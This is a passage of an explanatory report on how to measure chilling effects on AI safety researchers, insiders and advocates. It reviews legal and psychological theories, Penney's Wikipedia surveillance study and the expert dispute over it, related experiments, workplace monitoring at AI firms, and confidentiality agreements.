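# Measuring chilling effects on AI safety researchers, advocates and whistleblowers

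## What is a chilling effect, and whose speech is at stake?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or action because they fear legal, professional or social harm. The term comes from American constitutional law, and researchers now apply it to surveillance, online harassment and corporate lawsuits as well as censorship. In artificial intelligence (AI), it can affect safety-relevant speech, meaning any statement, publication, report or testimony about the risks of an AI system or the conduct of its developer. The companies that build these systems hold much of the evidence about them, so regulators, journalists and users often learn of a danger only because someone chose to disclose it.

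### Fear and calculation

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the phrase to a 1951 article by the legal scholar Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court took up the idea over the next two decades, often while striking down anti-communist laws. The best-known statement of the idea is in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics who must guarantee every fact will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", keeping quiet even about things that are true because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of doing so.

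Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) turned this into a theory. He defined an activity as chilled when people are deterred from it by fear of punishment, which can mean a fine, prison, civil liability or the loss of a government benefit. The fear extends to lawful speech because the legal process is fallible. Rules are imprecise and the people who apply them are unpredictable, so even someone who knows that a statement is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. Schauer distinguished this from what he called benign deterrence, in which a law discourages only the conduct that it validly forbids.

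He also described the subject as a branch of decision theory, and the reasoning fits on one line. A person speaks if

*B* > *p* × *C* + *e*

where *B* is the good the speaker expects from speaking, *p* the probability of punishment, *C* its cost and *e* the effort of speaking at all.

Suppose a researcher has found a safety flaw in an AI model and may lawfully publish it. Publication is worth $20,000 to the researcher, counting reputation and the satisfaction of having warned people. Writing it up takes $2,000 worth of effort, and a lawsuit would cost $500,000. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if the researcher puts the chance of a suit below 3.6 percent. At 2 percent, the expected cost is $12,000, and the researcher publishes. If the company then adds a vague clause to its terms of use and the researcher's estimate rises to 5 percent, the expected cost is $27,000, and the researcher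 stays silent, even though publishing is still lawful and nobody has sued.

A researcher deciding whether to give a warning counts the benefit to the public only as far as they care about it, even if the warning would save users a million dollars. A modest threat can therefore suppress speech worth far more than the threat costs to make.

Definitions differ on whose threats count. Youn (2013) defines the First Amendment version as an indirect effect of government action, which fits a constitution that restrains the state. Schauer's list also leaves out dismissal by a private employer. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project, cites a broader view from the European Court of Human Rights, which has warned that even the possibility of interference by the authorities or private parties can endanger opinion on public matters. The broader view fits AI better, since many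 of the people concerned have more to fear from an employer or a company's lawyers than from a prosecutor.

American courts also have not settled how much proof a claim of chilling needs. According to *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never set out a test. In *Laird v. Tatum*, it turned away people who said army surveillance had inhibited them, calling a "subjective" chill insufficient. But it strikes down vague or overbroad speech laws without requiring evidence that they have silenced anyone.

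### Conformity without calculation

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, thinks people seldom calculate the legal risk before deciding whether to speak. He argues that they rarely know the law in detail, and that experiments give little support to the idea that they weigh penalties before acting. He cites a review of research on criminal deterrence that found its effects to be "modest to negligible". He also points to chilling effects on legal activity, such as the fall in readership of Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance.

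In Penney's alternative, someone unsure how to act follows what others do or seem to expect. Penney relies on an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif sat people in a dark room, showed them a stationary point of light that appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. Their answers varied widely when they judged alone. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a shared figure, and they kept to it when they later judged alone. More relevant to chilling effects are experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, in which people facing ambiguous law relied mainly on social norms, and relied on them more as the ambiguity grew.

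Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, had already used social psychology to explain how surveillance affects speech. Penney gives his fullest account in his 2025 book *Chilling Effects*. In its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personalization, and the power or authority behind the threat. He adds that people can conform without noticing.

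Judging a dot of light is very different from deciding to report one's employer, and much of the research on deterrence concerns crime. An engineer who has signed a contract, and perhaps paid a lawyer to read it, may weigh the consequences more carefully than a burglar does. The theory can also be applied too broadly. Chen's *Book review* (2026) illustrates it with a crowded bus stop, where passengers form a line although no rule requires one and people scold anyone who cuts in. If this counts as chilling, so does ordinary politeness. Penney answers that chilling involves a greater threat than everyday conformity does, typically from a government, a rich company or a campaign of abuse. Even for someone who accepts his psychology, the definition should require a feared harm, because the concept is too broad without it.

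### What each account predicts

Both accounts imply that a threat aimed at one person will silence more speech than a general rule. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, gave internet users hypothetical scenarios. A new statute on online speech had the least effect on what they said they would do, surveillance by a government or company had more, and a legal threat sent to them personally had the most. He later drew a "chilling effects curve" through the results. The ordering is plausible, but it does little to decide between the theories, because a personal threat also raises *p*, and Penney accepts that such threats can deter in the ordinary way. The shape of the curve is even weaker evidence, because it has only three levels of personalization and a quadratic curve can pass through any three averages.

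The explanations are easier to tell apart when someone removes the legal risk. Suppose an AI company promises in writing never to sue researchers who report flaws. If researchers were quiet because they feared lawsuits, publications should recover soon after they come to believe the promise. If they were quiet because their peers were, the silence may continue until a few respected people publish and others see that publishing is now normal.

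The calculation and conformity accounts also point to different evidence. Calculation leads people to stay silent, so a paper never appears or an employee never writes a memo. Conformity can change what people say without reducing how much they say, as when a researcher still publishes but omits the company's name or softens the finding. It can even make speech more extreme if the speaker's group rewards extremity. Norton (2025) observes in *Fear and Free Speech* that fearful speakers often express themselves less or differently. Conformity is also harder to detect in interviews, because people who have conformed without noticing may sincerely report no pressure, whereas people who weighed a risk can describe it.

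The two can also operate together. An economist could add ostracism to *C*, but Penney's theory is still distinctive in its claim that much of the adjustment happens without people weighing the consequences.

### Silence that is not chilling

Companies can legitimately expect some silence from their employees. A developer that has spent heavily on a training method loses its advantage if an employee posts the details. Publishing an unpatched security flaw, or the exact prompts that make a model give dangerous instructions, can help attackers before it helps anybody else. Customers expect their data to stay private. Confidentiality can also protect candour, since staff may argue more openly about a risk if they do not expect their draft memos to appear in a newspaper. And a worried employee may have seen an alarming test result but not the later work that explained it. People who accept duties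 of confidentiality in return for pay and access, and then keep them, are not victims of chilling, and their silence is an example of Schauer's benign deterrence.

Confidentiality agreements chill speech when fear of breaching them also deters lawful statements. An engineer who keeps a training method secret is honouring a contract. But the same engineer might know that the company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised, and the law might permit telling a regulator. If the engineer stays quiet because the contract's definition of "confidential" might cover this too, that is a chilling effect, whatever the company intended. Employees can find it hard to tell which disclosures the law protects, because protection can depend on the country, the recipient and how much detail the speaker gives away. This is the kind of uncertainty Schauer had in mind. A narrow agreement that lists what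 is secret and states what employees may still report gives the company most of what it needs while deterring much less lawful speech.

Silence caused by futility looks the same from outside as silence caused by fear. If publishing is worth only $1,500 to the researcher who found the safety flaw, because nobody seems likely to act on it, and the effort is valued at $2,000, the researcher stays silent even when *p* is zero. Legal protection would not change that decision, but a regulator known to read such reports might. Real cases mix the two causes. When a company ignores a warning and then dismisses the person who gave it, colleagues learn that speaking is both useless and dangerous.

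People also sometimes stay silent because they have nothing to report. When five employees complain in a year, the reporting rate, meaning the share of people with a concern who raise it, is 100 percent if only those five were worried and 10 percent if fifty were. To call silence a chilling effect is to claim that people would have said more, or said it differently, had the threat not existed.

### Insiders, outside researchers and advocates

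Three groups produce most of the speech in question, and they are exposed in different ways.

- **Insiders**, the current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, may sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing specified information, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even with public facts, and they depend on the company for pay and references; without them the public loses its closest view of tests and decisions made before a product's release.
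- **Outside researchers**, among them evaluators who test a company's models without working for it, need access that the company can withdraw and work under terms of use that it may try to enforce in court; without them nobody independent checks what the company reports about its own systems.
- **Advocates**, the charities and campaign groups that press for rules on AI, face lawsuits, subpoenas and audits that consume money and staff time even when they come to nothing; without them lawmakers hear a debate tilted toward the firms they might regulate.

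A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, whether to managers, a regulator, the press or the public. Retaliation is harm done to someone because they spoke up, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or exclusion from work. One form is the strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), which is brought mainly to burden a critic. Two University of Denver professors coined the term in the 1980s after seeing construction companies threaten citizens who had criticised them over environmental abuses. Under the decision rule, even a hopeless suit can deter speech, because the defendant pays for lawyers whether or not the case succeeds, so *C* is large as soon as the suit is served.

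Each theory may fit some of these groups better than others. An advocacy organisation with a board, a budget and a lawyer probably weighs the legal risks of publishing against the benefits, much as Schauer describes. An insider deciding whether to raise a concern in a meeting where no colleague has raised one is more like the participants in Sherif's experiment, who were unsure what they were seeing and relied on one another's judgments.

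## Why is silence hard to measure?

Measuring a chilling effect means comparing what people said with the counterfactual, which is what they would have said without the threat. Researchers can count what people said in papers, complaints or testimony, but they cannot observe the counterfactual. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), an article on Wikipedia use, quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on the resulting dilemma. Often the main evidence is a person's own statement that they were chilled. If courts or researchers accept such statements at face value, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but if they insist on empirical proof, they will often be asking for something nobody can produce.

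### Counting reports

The obvious approach is to count reports before and after a threat. If nobody reports twice, the number of reports at a company in a year is

reports = staff × share with a concern × reporting rate

In a hypothetical AI company with 1,000 staff, 10 percent have a safety concern and 40 percent of those people raise it, which makes 40 reports. The company then dismisses one of the people who spoke. The next year, 15 percent of staff have a concern and 30 percent of them raise it, which makes 45 reports. Reports have gone up even though the reporting rate has fallen by a quarter and the number of worried people who say nothing has risen from 60 to 105. If 40 percent had still been willing to speak, the company would have received 60 reports, 15 more than it did.

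The number of reports can also fall for good reasons. Suppose the company fixes its worst problems, so that only 5 percent of its 1,000 staff have a concern, and 60 percent of those raise it. Reports drop to 30, even though staff who have a concern are more likely to raise it than before.

To calculate the reporting rate, researchers therefore need to know how many people had something to report, perhaps from an anonymous survey. Even then, a lower rate does not prove that fear kept people from reporting. In the year after the dismissal, 40 of the original 100 worried people might report, as before. The 50 newly worried people might have milder concerns, which staff seldom raise in any year, and only 5 might report them. The total is again 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, but the dismissal has silenced nobody. Researchers would have to ask in the survey how serious each concern was to tell the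 two cases apart.

At this scale, the share of worried people who speak can also change by chance. If each person decides independently and the true odds of speaking have not changed, a gap as wide as the one between 40 out of 100 and 45 out of 150 will still appear about one time in ten. A single company may have too few worried employees for a before-and-after comparison to reliably show a change.

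### The people who are missing

Researchers can easily study whistleblowers who give interviews and critics who publish, but these are the people whom the threat failed to stop. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) contains an unusually clear example. The plaintiffs said that Army surveillance had chilled free speech, yet their lawyer conceded that they were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled". He argued that they had to represent millions of less courageous Americans. There may have been millions of such people, but those frightened into silence seldom volunteer to be plaintiffs.

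Departures distort surveys in a similar way. In the company with 150 worried staff, of whom 45 spoke, 50 of the silent ones might resign and be replaced by people who have no concerns. A survey at the end of the year would then find 100 worried employees, 45 of whom reported. The apparent reporting rate would be 45 percent, higher than before the dismissal, because nearly half of the people who might have described the chill had left. Including former employees would help, although some may have signed agreements that make them reluctant to answer.

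People who stayed silent may misreport their reasons when asked. They may blame fear to help win a lawsuit or excuse their silence, or deny being afraid because they like their employer or doubt that the survey is anonymous. List experiments, which estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without any respondent having to admit to it, can reduce deliberate concealment. They help less when people misunderstand their own motives, as Penney's conformity theory suggests many do.

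Researchers can have little to check such answers against, as Britain's libel debate shows. In *Online chilling effects in England and Wales*, Judith Townend writes that the law's influence on what journalists cover is largely a matter of supposition, because public records are inadequate and consistent data are hard to collect. In 2013 she surveyed digital journalists and news bloggers about their experiences and perceptions. Such surveys can reveal what worries working writers, but they miss people who gave up writing and cannot show what respondents would have published under a different law.

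A threat can also provoke its target to speak while deterring others. In 2023 New Jersey began investigating First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion charity, over concerns that its websites might have misled donors and clients. The state subpoenaed information about its donors, and the charity sued, according to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*. Its case reached the US Supreme Court and attracted supporting briefs from groups across the political spectrum. But donors told the court that they would have been less likely to give had they known that the state might obtain their names, according to McDonnell (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, an analysis for an anti-abortion group that filed one of the briefs. A researcher who looked only at the charity's public activity would have missed the donors, whom the subpoena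 was most likely to deter.

A lawsuit against one critic of an AI company might silence 20 employees and prompt 25 outside commentators to speak, raising the number of people speaking by 5. But the commentators cannot supply what the employees know, so a combined count hides the loss. A study should count insiders, outside researchers and advocates separately, and look at what they disclose as well as how often they speak.

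### Kendrick's criticism and the courts

American courts have often relied on chilling effects without much evidence of their size. Leslie Kendrick's 2013 law review article *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* examines rules that make speakers' liability depend on their state of mind. Under *Sullivan*, for example, a public official who sues for libel must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts justify such rules with Brennan's argument about cautious critics.

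Kendrick objected that this requires two predictions about situations nobody has observed. A court has to guess how much true speech a stricter rule would deter, and then how much of it a particular remedy would restore. It might suspect that liability for every honest mistake would frighten newspapers and still not know whether they also need protection from liability for careless mistakes. She reviewed litigation data, quantitative comparisons, interviews, surveys and economic models, and concluded that they could not support choices this precise. She accepted that chilling is real and thought courts should take it into account even though they cannot measure it, but she objected to treating it as the sole justification for a precise legal rule.

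She was not the first to doubt the evidence. Schauer himself had called the theory's assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable" in 1978.

Penney's later Wikipedia study answers part of this. It used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a series before and after a dated event, and found that readership fell immediately after June 2013 and that the longer-term trend changed too. This is good evidence that researchers can detect a chilling effect. But the study could use Wikipedia's counts of article views, and nobody counts the memos that engineers decide not to write. The finding also helps much less with Kendrick's second prediction, because a fall in traffic does not show which legal rule would reverse it. Likewise, proof that a dismissal had silenced AI engineers would not show whether a legislature should ban non-disparagement agreements, pay for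 whistleblowers' lawyers or set up a hotline.

Courts have been much more demanding when people sue because they feel chilled. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Laird*, the Supreme Court divided five to four, and the majority required "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The Court had accepted chilling arguments before, but from people subject to some rule or penalty, such as teachers who faced dismissal over a vague loyalty law. The Army's surveillance required nothing of the *Laird* plaintiffs. The majority also feared that such lawsuits would turn judges into permanent supervisors of the executive.

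The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) case had more evidence of harm. Lawyers, journalists' organisations and human rights groups who spoke to people abroad challenged a 2008 law that widened the government's power to intercept foreign communications. They said the risk of interception led them to avoid some calls and emails, speak in generalities and travel to meet people in person. By another five-to-four vote, the Court held that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves" in response to a hypothetical danger. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, anyone could gain the right to sue by buying a plane ticket. It also gave no weight to the possibility that the plaintiffs' contacts were afraid to talk. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought interception was as likely as most future events that common sense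 tells people to expect.

In both cases, the Court decided only that the plaintiffs could not sue. It did not find that surveillance had left speech unchanged, so a researcher would be wrong to cite the rulings as evidence against chilling.

The First Choice case, decided in April 2026, had the opposite outcome. All nine justices agreed that the demand for donor information had already injured the charity, even though no court had enforced the subpoena. They distinguished *Laird* because the state had targeted this organisation for investigation. Donors' statements counted in the charity's favour, whereas statements from frightened contacts had carried little weight in *Clapper*, and the justices were willing to draw common-sense inferences about how donors would react. But as McDonnell notes, the case was at an early stage, where judges take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and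 the issue was whether the state had burdened the charity's rights "at all". The size of the burden did not matter, although it is usually the main thing a researcher needs to find out.

### What a convincing study needs

If a threat silences people, their speech should change after they learn of it, and at a plausible speed. This was a problem for the *Clapper* plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court observed that they had similar reasons to take precautions before the 2008 law, and that the government had allegedly monitored one lawyer's client under older powers. In AI, hotline calls might drop within days of a dismissal. Scientific papers take months to write, so a drop in publications the following week would more likely have another cause. The data should also cover enough time afterwards to show whether the effect lasts, since some scholars expected people to get used to online surveillance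 and return to their old habits.

**Measuring a chilling effect requires a comparison group.** Suppose the reporting rate falls from 40 to 30 percent at a company that dismissed someone, and from 40 to 36 percent at a similar company that did not. Something else probably accounts for 4 points of the fall, which leaves 6 for the dismissal. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It underestimates the effect if news of the dismissal also frightened staff at the second company. This is a serious problem in AI because there are few large developers and employees move between them.

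**A chilling effect should be stronger where the threat is stronger.** A dismissal should deter people on the same team, or foreign employees who would lose their visas with their jobs, more than staff with little to fear. But teammates may also have shared the dismissed person's concerns, and may have resigned or spoken up for that reason. The best comparison is between people who have similar concerns but face different risks.

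**No other explanation should fit the evidence better.** Penney had to account for war, which can change what people read on Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to surveillance. At an AI company, public warnings might fall because managers fixed the problem. In that case, an anonymous survey should find fewer people with concerns, and those who still have them should be as willing to speak as before. If staff have moved to a new internal channel, reports there should rise as public warnings fall. If fear is responsible, the survey should find as many concerns as before but fewer people raising them anywhere, especially among those with the most to lose.

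## What happens when people learn they are being watched?

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from its systems. The documents showed that the agency collected internet communications on a vast scale, in part through PRISM, a programme that obtained data from large American technology companies. The surveillance had begun earlier, but the public learned of it that month. Researchers could therefore treat June 2013 as the start of the perceived threat and look for a sudden change in what people did online.

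### Wikipedia before and after the leaks

Penney chose Wikipedia because anyone can obtain raw counts of how often readers open each article. To find articles that might make a reader nervous, he took a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media and matched its terrorism terms to 48 English-language articles. The articles ranged from "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" to "Nigeria" and "pirates". He used the list as a ready-made selection of topics that the government associated with terrorism, and did not assume that readers knew about it.

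He then paid 415 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate the topics from 1 to 5. On average they gave 1.95 for how likely reading about a topic was to get them into trouble, and 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Most topics worried them only mildly, though "improvised explosive device" scored 3.46 for avoidance.

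The 48 articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney analysed the monthly totals as an interrupted time series, fitting one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

*Y* = *b0* + *b1*·*t* + *b2*·*D* + *b3*·(*t* − *T*)·*D*

Here *Y* is the number of views in a month, *t* counts the months, *T* is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. *b0* is the starting level, and *b1* is the monthly growth before the leaks. *b2* is the immediate effect, the gap in June 2013 between the new line and where the old line would have been. *b3* is the change in trend, so after the leaks views grow by *b1* + *b3* each month. If readers are frightened at first and later relax, *b2* is negative and *b3* positive. If they grow steadily more cautious, both are negative.

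Across all 48 articles, the immediate change (*b2*) was a loss of 995,085 views, more than 30 percent of the May 2013 total, and the change in trend (*b3*) was not statistically significant. But two months distorted the series. When Israel and Hamas fought in November 2012 and July 2014, the article on Hamas drew 928,533 and 1,220,490 views, against an average of about 72,000 in other months. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25 percent, but the trend now reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. Publicity for the study, which Penney published in 2016, put the fall at nearly 30 percent.

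| Articles | Immediate change, June 2013 | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | down more than 30% | no significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | down just under 25% | from +41,421 to −26,092 views |
| 30 on terrorism, rated most sensitive | down about 26% | from +26,130 to −12,030 views |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | down about 19% | no significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | down 2%, not significant | no significant change |
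| All English Wikipedia | down 15% | no significant change |

The last three rows are comparisons. Penney reasoned that readers interested in security would also look up federal agencies, bridges and ports, but would see no danger in doing so. He also checked 26 of the site's most popular articles, such as "Google" and "Breaking Bad", and found no significant change.

Views of the whole encyclopedia fell by 15 percent in June 2013, so Penney subtracted that from the fall for the terrorism articles, which left 10 or 11 points. Views of the articles on security agencies, which serve as a comparison, fell by 19 percent, only 7 points less than views of the most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney called the 19 percent fall insignificant, although his results give a p-value of 0.010. After he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous one, the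 fall was 7 percent for the security articles and 25 percent for the terrorism articles. The excess attributable to fear could therefore be 7 points without the correction or 18 with it.

The estimate of a lasting effect depends even more on the method. The equation's counterfactual is the old trend continued in a straight line. For the 47 articles, that line rises from about 2.3 million monthly views at the start of 2012 to about 3.6 million by August 2014, when the fitted figure is about 2.0 million. Treating the whole gap as a lasting effect assumes that interest in these topics would otherwise have grown by more than half in under three years.

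### The government's statistician

The study soon became evidence in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed against the NSA in 2015 on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations. Penney (2018) presented his findings as an expert for Wikimedia in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, and the Justice Department hired a statistical consultant to examine them.

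*Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) plotted each article separately and found that 35 of the 48 reached their highest monthly view count before May 2013, 11 after the leaks, and two in May itself. It concluded that the leaks could not have caused the decline. *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) answered that Penney's model never required a peak in May. Penney is right, because a single busy news month can set an article's record, and a chilling effect means only that people read less than they otherwise would have.

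Timing is a more serious problem when views of all the articles are added together. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the public learned of PRISM. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April. Views of "ammonium nitrate", a fertiliser used in some explosives, reached 138,363 that month, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. A temporary rise in interest after the bombing would be followed by a drop in views even if nobody feared surveillance.

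Penney tested this by refitting the model with the break in March, April or May instead of June. June fitted better in 46 of 48 comparisons. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) pointed out that many of these comparisons were duplicates, because a model of total views and a model of average views are the same model in different units. More importantly, each alternative still had a single break, so none included a temporary surge in April followed by a return to normal, the pattern one would expect after a bombing.

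The Boston bombing also weakens what would otherwise be Penney's best evidence, the clear fall among the most sensitive topics. The four articles his raters found most sensitive were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate". These were also the articles readers were most likely to open after the bombing, so a fading news story and a chilling effect would produce much the same pattern. Penney replaced the April figure for "ammonium nitrate" with the average of its neighbours and still found a decline. Salzberg objected that the count was correct and that statisticians should replace only errors this way.

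Penney defended adding the articles together because individual counts are noisy and he wanted to measure an effect on the whole population. Salzberg replied that the differences between articles were systematic, and that some of the estimated effects lost statistical significance when he fitted the model to each article separately. A difference-in-differences comparison is persuasive only if the groups were following similar trends beforehand, and Salzberg showed that these were not. Before the leaks, views of the terrorism articles were rising, views of the infrastructure articles were falling, and views of the security and popular articles showed no clear trend.

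Not all of Salzberg's criticisms were sound. He said that about 95 percent of the monthly totals should fall inside the 95 percent confidence band around Penney's trend lines, but only 16 of the 32 did. That band shows how uncertain the position of each line is, so many individual months will normally fall outside it.

The school year and the growth of mobile browsing may also have affected the size and duration of the fall. A Wikimedia employee testified that use of English Wikipedia tends to dip in summer because students are away. Penney saw no reason why people would read less about terrorism in summer than in spring, but views of the terrorism articles had also fallen in the summer of 2012, a year before the leaks. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that Penney's counts covered only desktop views. According to Salzberg, mobile devices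 accounted for about 12 percent of Wikipedia views in January 2012 and 32 percent by August 2014. That shift alone would cut desktop views by 23 percent if people read as much as before. It would not cause a sudden drop in one month, but it could contribute to a gradual decline.

Salzberg also collected view counts from July 2015 to November 2018. After a rough adjustment for mobile readers, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above the level of 2012 to 2014. The adjustment partly answers Penney's objection that the later figures included mobile readers and his own did not. But views surged around major attacks, including those in Paris in November 2015, so the recovery may reflect more terrorism as well as less fear of surveillance.

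The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. Given the experts' exchange, some readers probably did avoid these articles in the summer of 2013, but a permanent change as large as Penney estimated is doubtful.

### Searches after the same leaks

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already studied the leaks using Google Trends data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity. They found that after June 2013 people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too. Sensitive searches fell 5 percent in the version of the paper that Penney used as a model for his own study.

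Google Trends gives only relative popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, so nobody can convert the result into a number of lost searches. The data also stopped in December 2013, and some users may have made the same searches on another search engine. Salzberg noted that when Marthews and Tucker added variables in a 2017 version, one estimate became smaller and lost statistical significance. Their finding still adds to the Wikipedia study because it comes from a different website and raters judged the sensitivity of each term. Since the effect was much smaller, 25 or 30 percent may not be typical.

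Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour after the leaks but that the change "faded quickly". Penney noted that the study covered a short period and that Bing's users may be unusual. Even so, two of the three web studies offer little support for a permanent chill, and the third depends on a projection.

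### Experiments and surveys

Web data cannot show why someone did not open a page. An experiment can vary the threat of surveillance while keeping the news, the season and the device the same. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, published an experiment on people's willingness to post online. She showed some of her 255 participants a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All the participants then saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. They said whether they would comment on it, share it or like it, and what they thought most other Americans believed about the airstrikes.

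In Stoycheff's study, the effect of the reminder depended on whether people thought others agreed with them and whether they considered surveillance justified. Only those who accepted surveillance as necessary became less willing to express a minority view when they thought they were being watched. This fits Penney's idea of conformity better than it fits fear of prosecution, since commenting on an airstrike is lawful and these participants trusted the government's reasons for watching. But participants reported what they would do about an invented post, and an effect that appears only in subgroups of a 255-person sample needs replication.

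Stoycheff drew on the "spiral of silence", a theory Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. It holds that people fear isolation and so keep quiet when they believe their view is unpopular, which makes the view look rarer still. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.10 between perceived support for an opinion and willingness to express it, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between people. The relationship was no weaker online than offline. It was considerably stronger when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about an issue that affected them directly. An average taken mostly from conversations with strangers may therefore understate the pressure among people who know one another.

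In Penney's 2017 survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, respondents said personal legal threats would deter them more than surveillance would. Younger people and women were more likely to say they would hold back. The comparison between threats is more reliable than any single percentage because each respondent considered several threats. People may overstate how cautious they would be, but they have less reason to exaggerate more for one threat than for another.

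Penney describes a 2013 experiment in which Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert tested whether the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people behave more conventionally. They found little sign of this chilling effect, but cautioned that participants had chosen whether to accept publicity, so those who did may already have been inclined to conform.

In 2024 Kiley Seymour and colleagues reported a more recent experiment, on reactions that people do not control. Some of the 54 participants knew they were being monitored by cameras, and this group became aware of faces faster in a task that at first hid the images from conscious sight. Detecting a face is very different from deciding whether to speak, but the result makes it more plausible that surveillance can affect people without their noticing, as Penney's theory requires.

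### Monitoring of staff at AI companies

The evidence about AI companies is mostly news reports of what employers have done. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. The dismissal is disputed, but colleagues who believe his account could reasonably conclude that asking an outsider for advice on safety is dangerous.

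The Verge reported in February 2025 that Meta had dismissed about 20 employees for leaking confidential information. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told workers who help train its chatbot, Grok, to install software that tracks the websites and applications they use. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had tightened security by using fingerprint checks and limiting knowledge of sensitive projects to selected staff.

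AI companies have good reasons for such controls, since thieves and foreign governments want their models and an employee with access to customers' data can do great harm. Much of the deterrence is probably benign in Schauer's sense, but monitoring chills lawful speech when employees believe that the same records could identify someone who has contacted a regulator, or when nobody has told them which communications the company inspects. News reports show that some companies investigate leaks and track staff, but they do not measure what employees stopped saying as a result.

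### From anonymous readers to a small workforce

A Wikipedia reader in 2013 who was curious about dirty bombs lost almost nothing by reading about something else, so in Schauer's terms *B* was tiny and even a remote fear could outweigh it. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous may care a great deal about saying so, and may accept a risk that would deter a casual reader. The 25 percent fall in page views therefore can't be used to estimate how many engineers would stay silent.

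Other differences point towards a stronger effect. The readers were hidden among millions, and few had any reason to think the NSA would single them out. In an AI company, access logs may show that only 12 people opened a certain test report. If a journalist quotes it, all 12 become suspects, including the 11 who said nothing. Limiting access to a project to protect its secrets also makes any source easier to find. An identified employee could lose a salary, unvested shares and sometimes a visa, while a reader who worried about the NSA could seldom name a specific penalty. The surveillance that employees face is thus closer to the personal threat in Penney's survey than to the general awareness that followed the Snowden leaks. Coworkers also know one another, and Matthes and colleagues found stronger pressure to conform among people who do.

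Penney's method is harder to transfer than the theory. Penney had 81 million page views and a widely known date, June 2013. The hypothetical company with 1,000 staff and 40 reports a year would receive three or four reports a month, too few to fit a reliable trend. Employees may also learn about monitoring gradually, through rumours and small changes to their laptops, which would leave no clear date for comparing reports before and after.

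Employees can also move a conversation elsewhere, as Google's users could switch to another search engine. If they stop discussing safety on the company's messaging system but continue on their own phones, the company's records will make it look as if the discussion has ended. Managers may still lose out, because they cannot act on concerns that staff raise only in private messages.

The web studies probably apply most directly to what employees read. Before reporting a danger, someone may look up whistleblower law, a regulator's contact form or a lawyer's phone number. Doing this on a monitored work laptop is much like opening the "dirty bomb" article in the summer of 2013, because it is lawful and easy to put off but leaves a record. An employee who avoids these pages may never learn that the law would have protected the report.

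## What do secrecy and non-disparagement agreements suppress?

A contract makes the threat more explicit than monitoring does, because the employee has signed a document that describes the forbidden speech. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) alone bars an engineer from revealing how the company trained an unreleased model, but allows the engineer to tell a newspaper that the company's published safety report is careless. Adding a non-disparagement agreement bars that criticism too, even though anyone can check the report.

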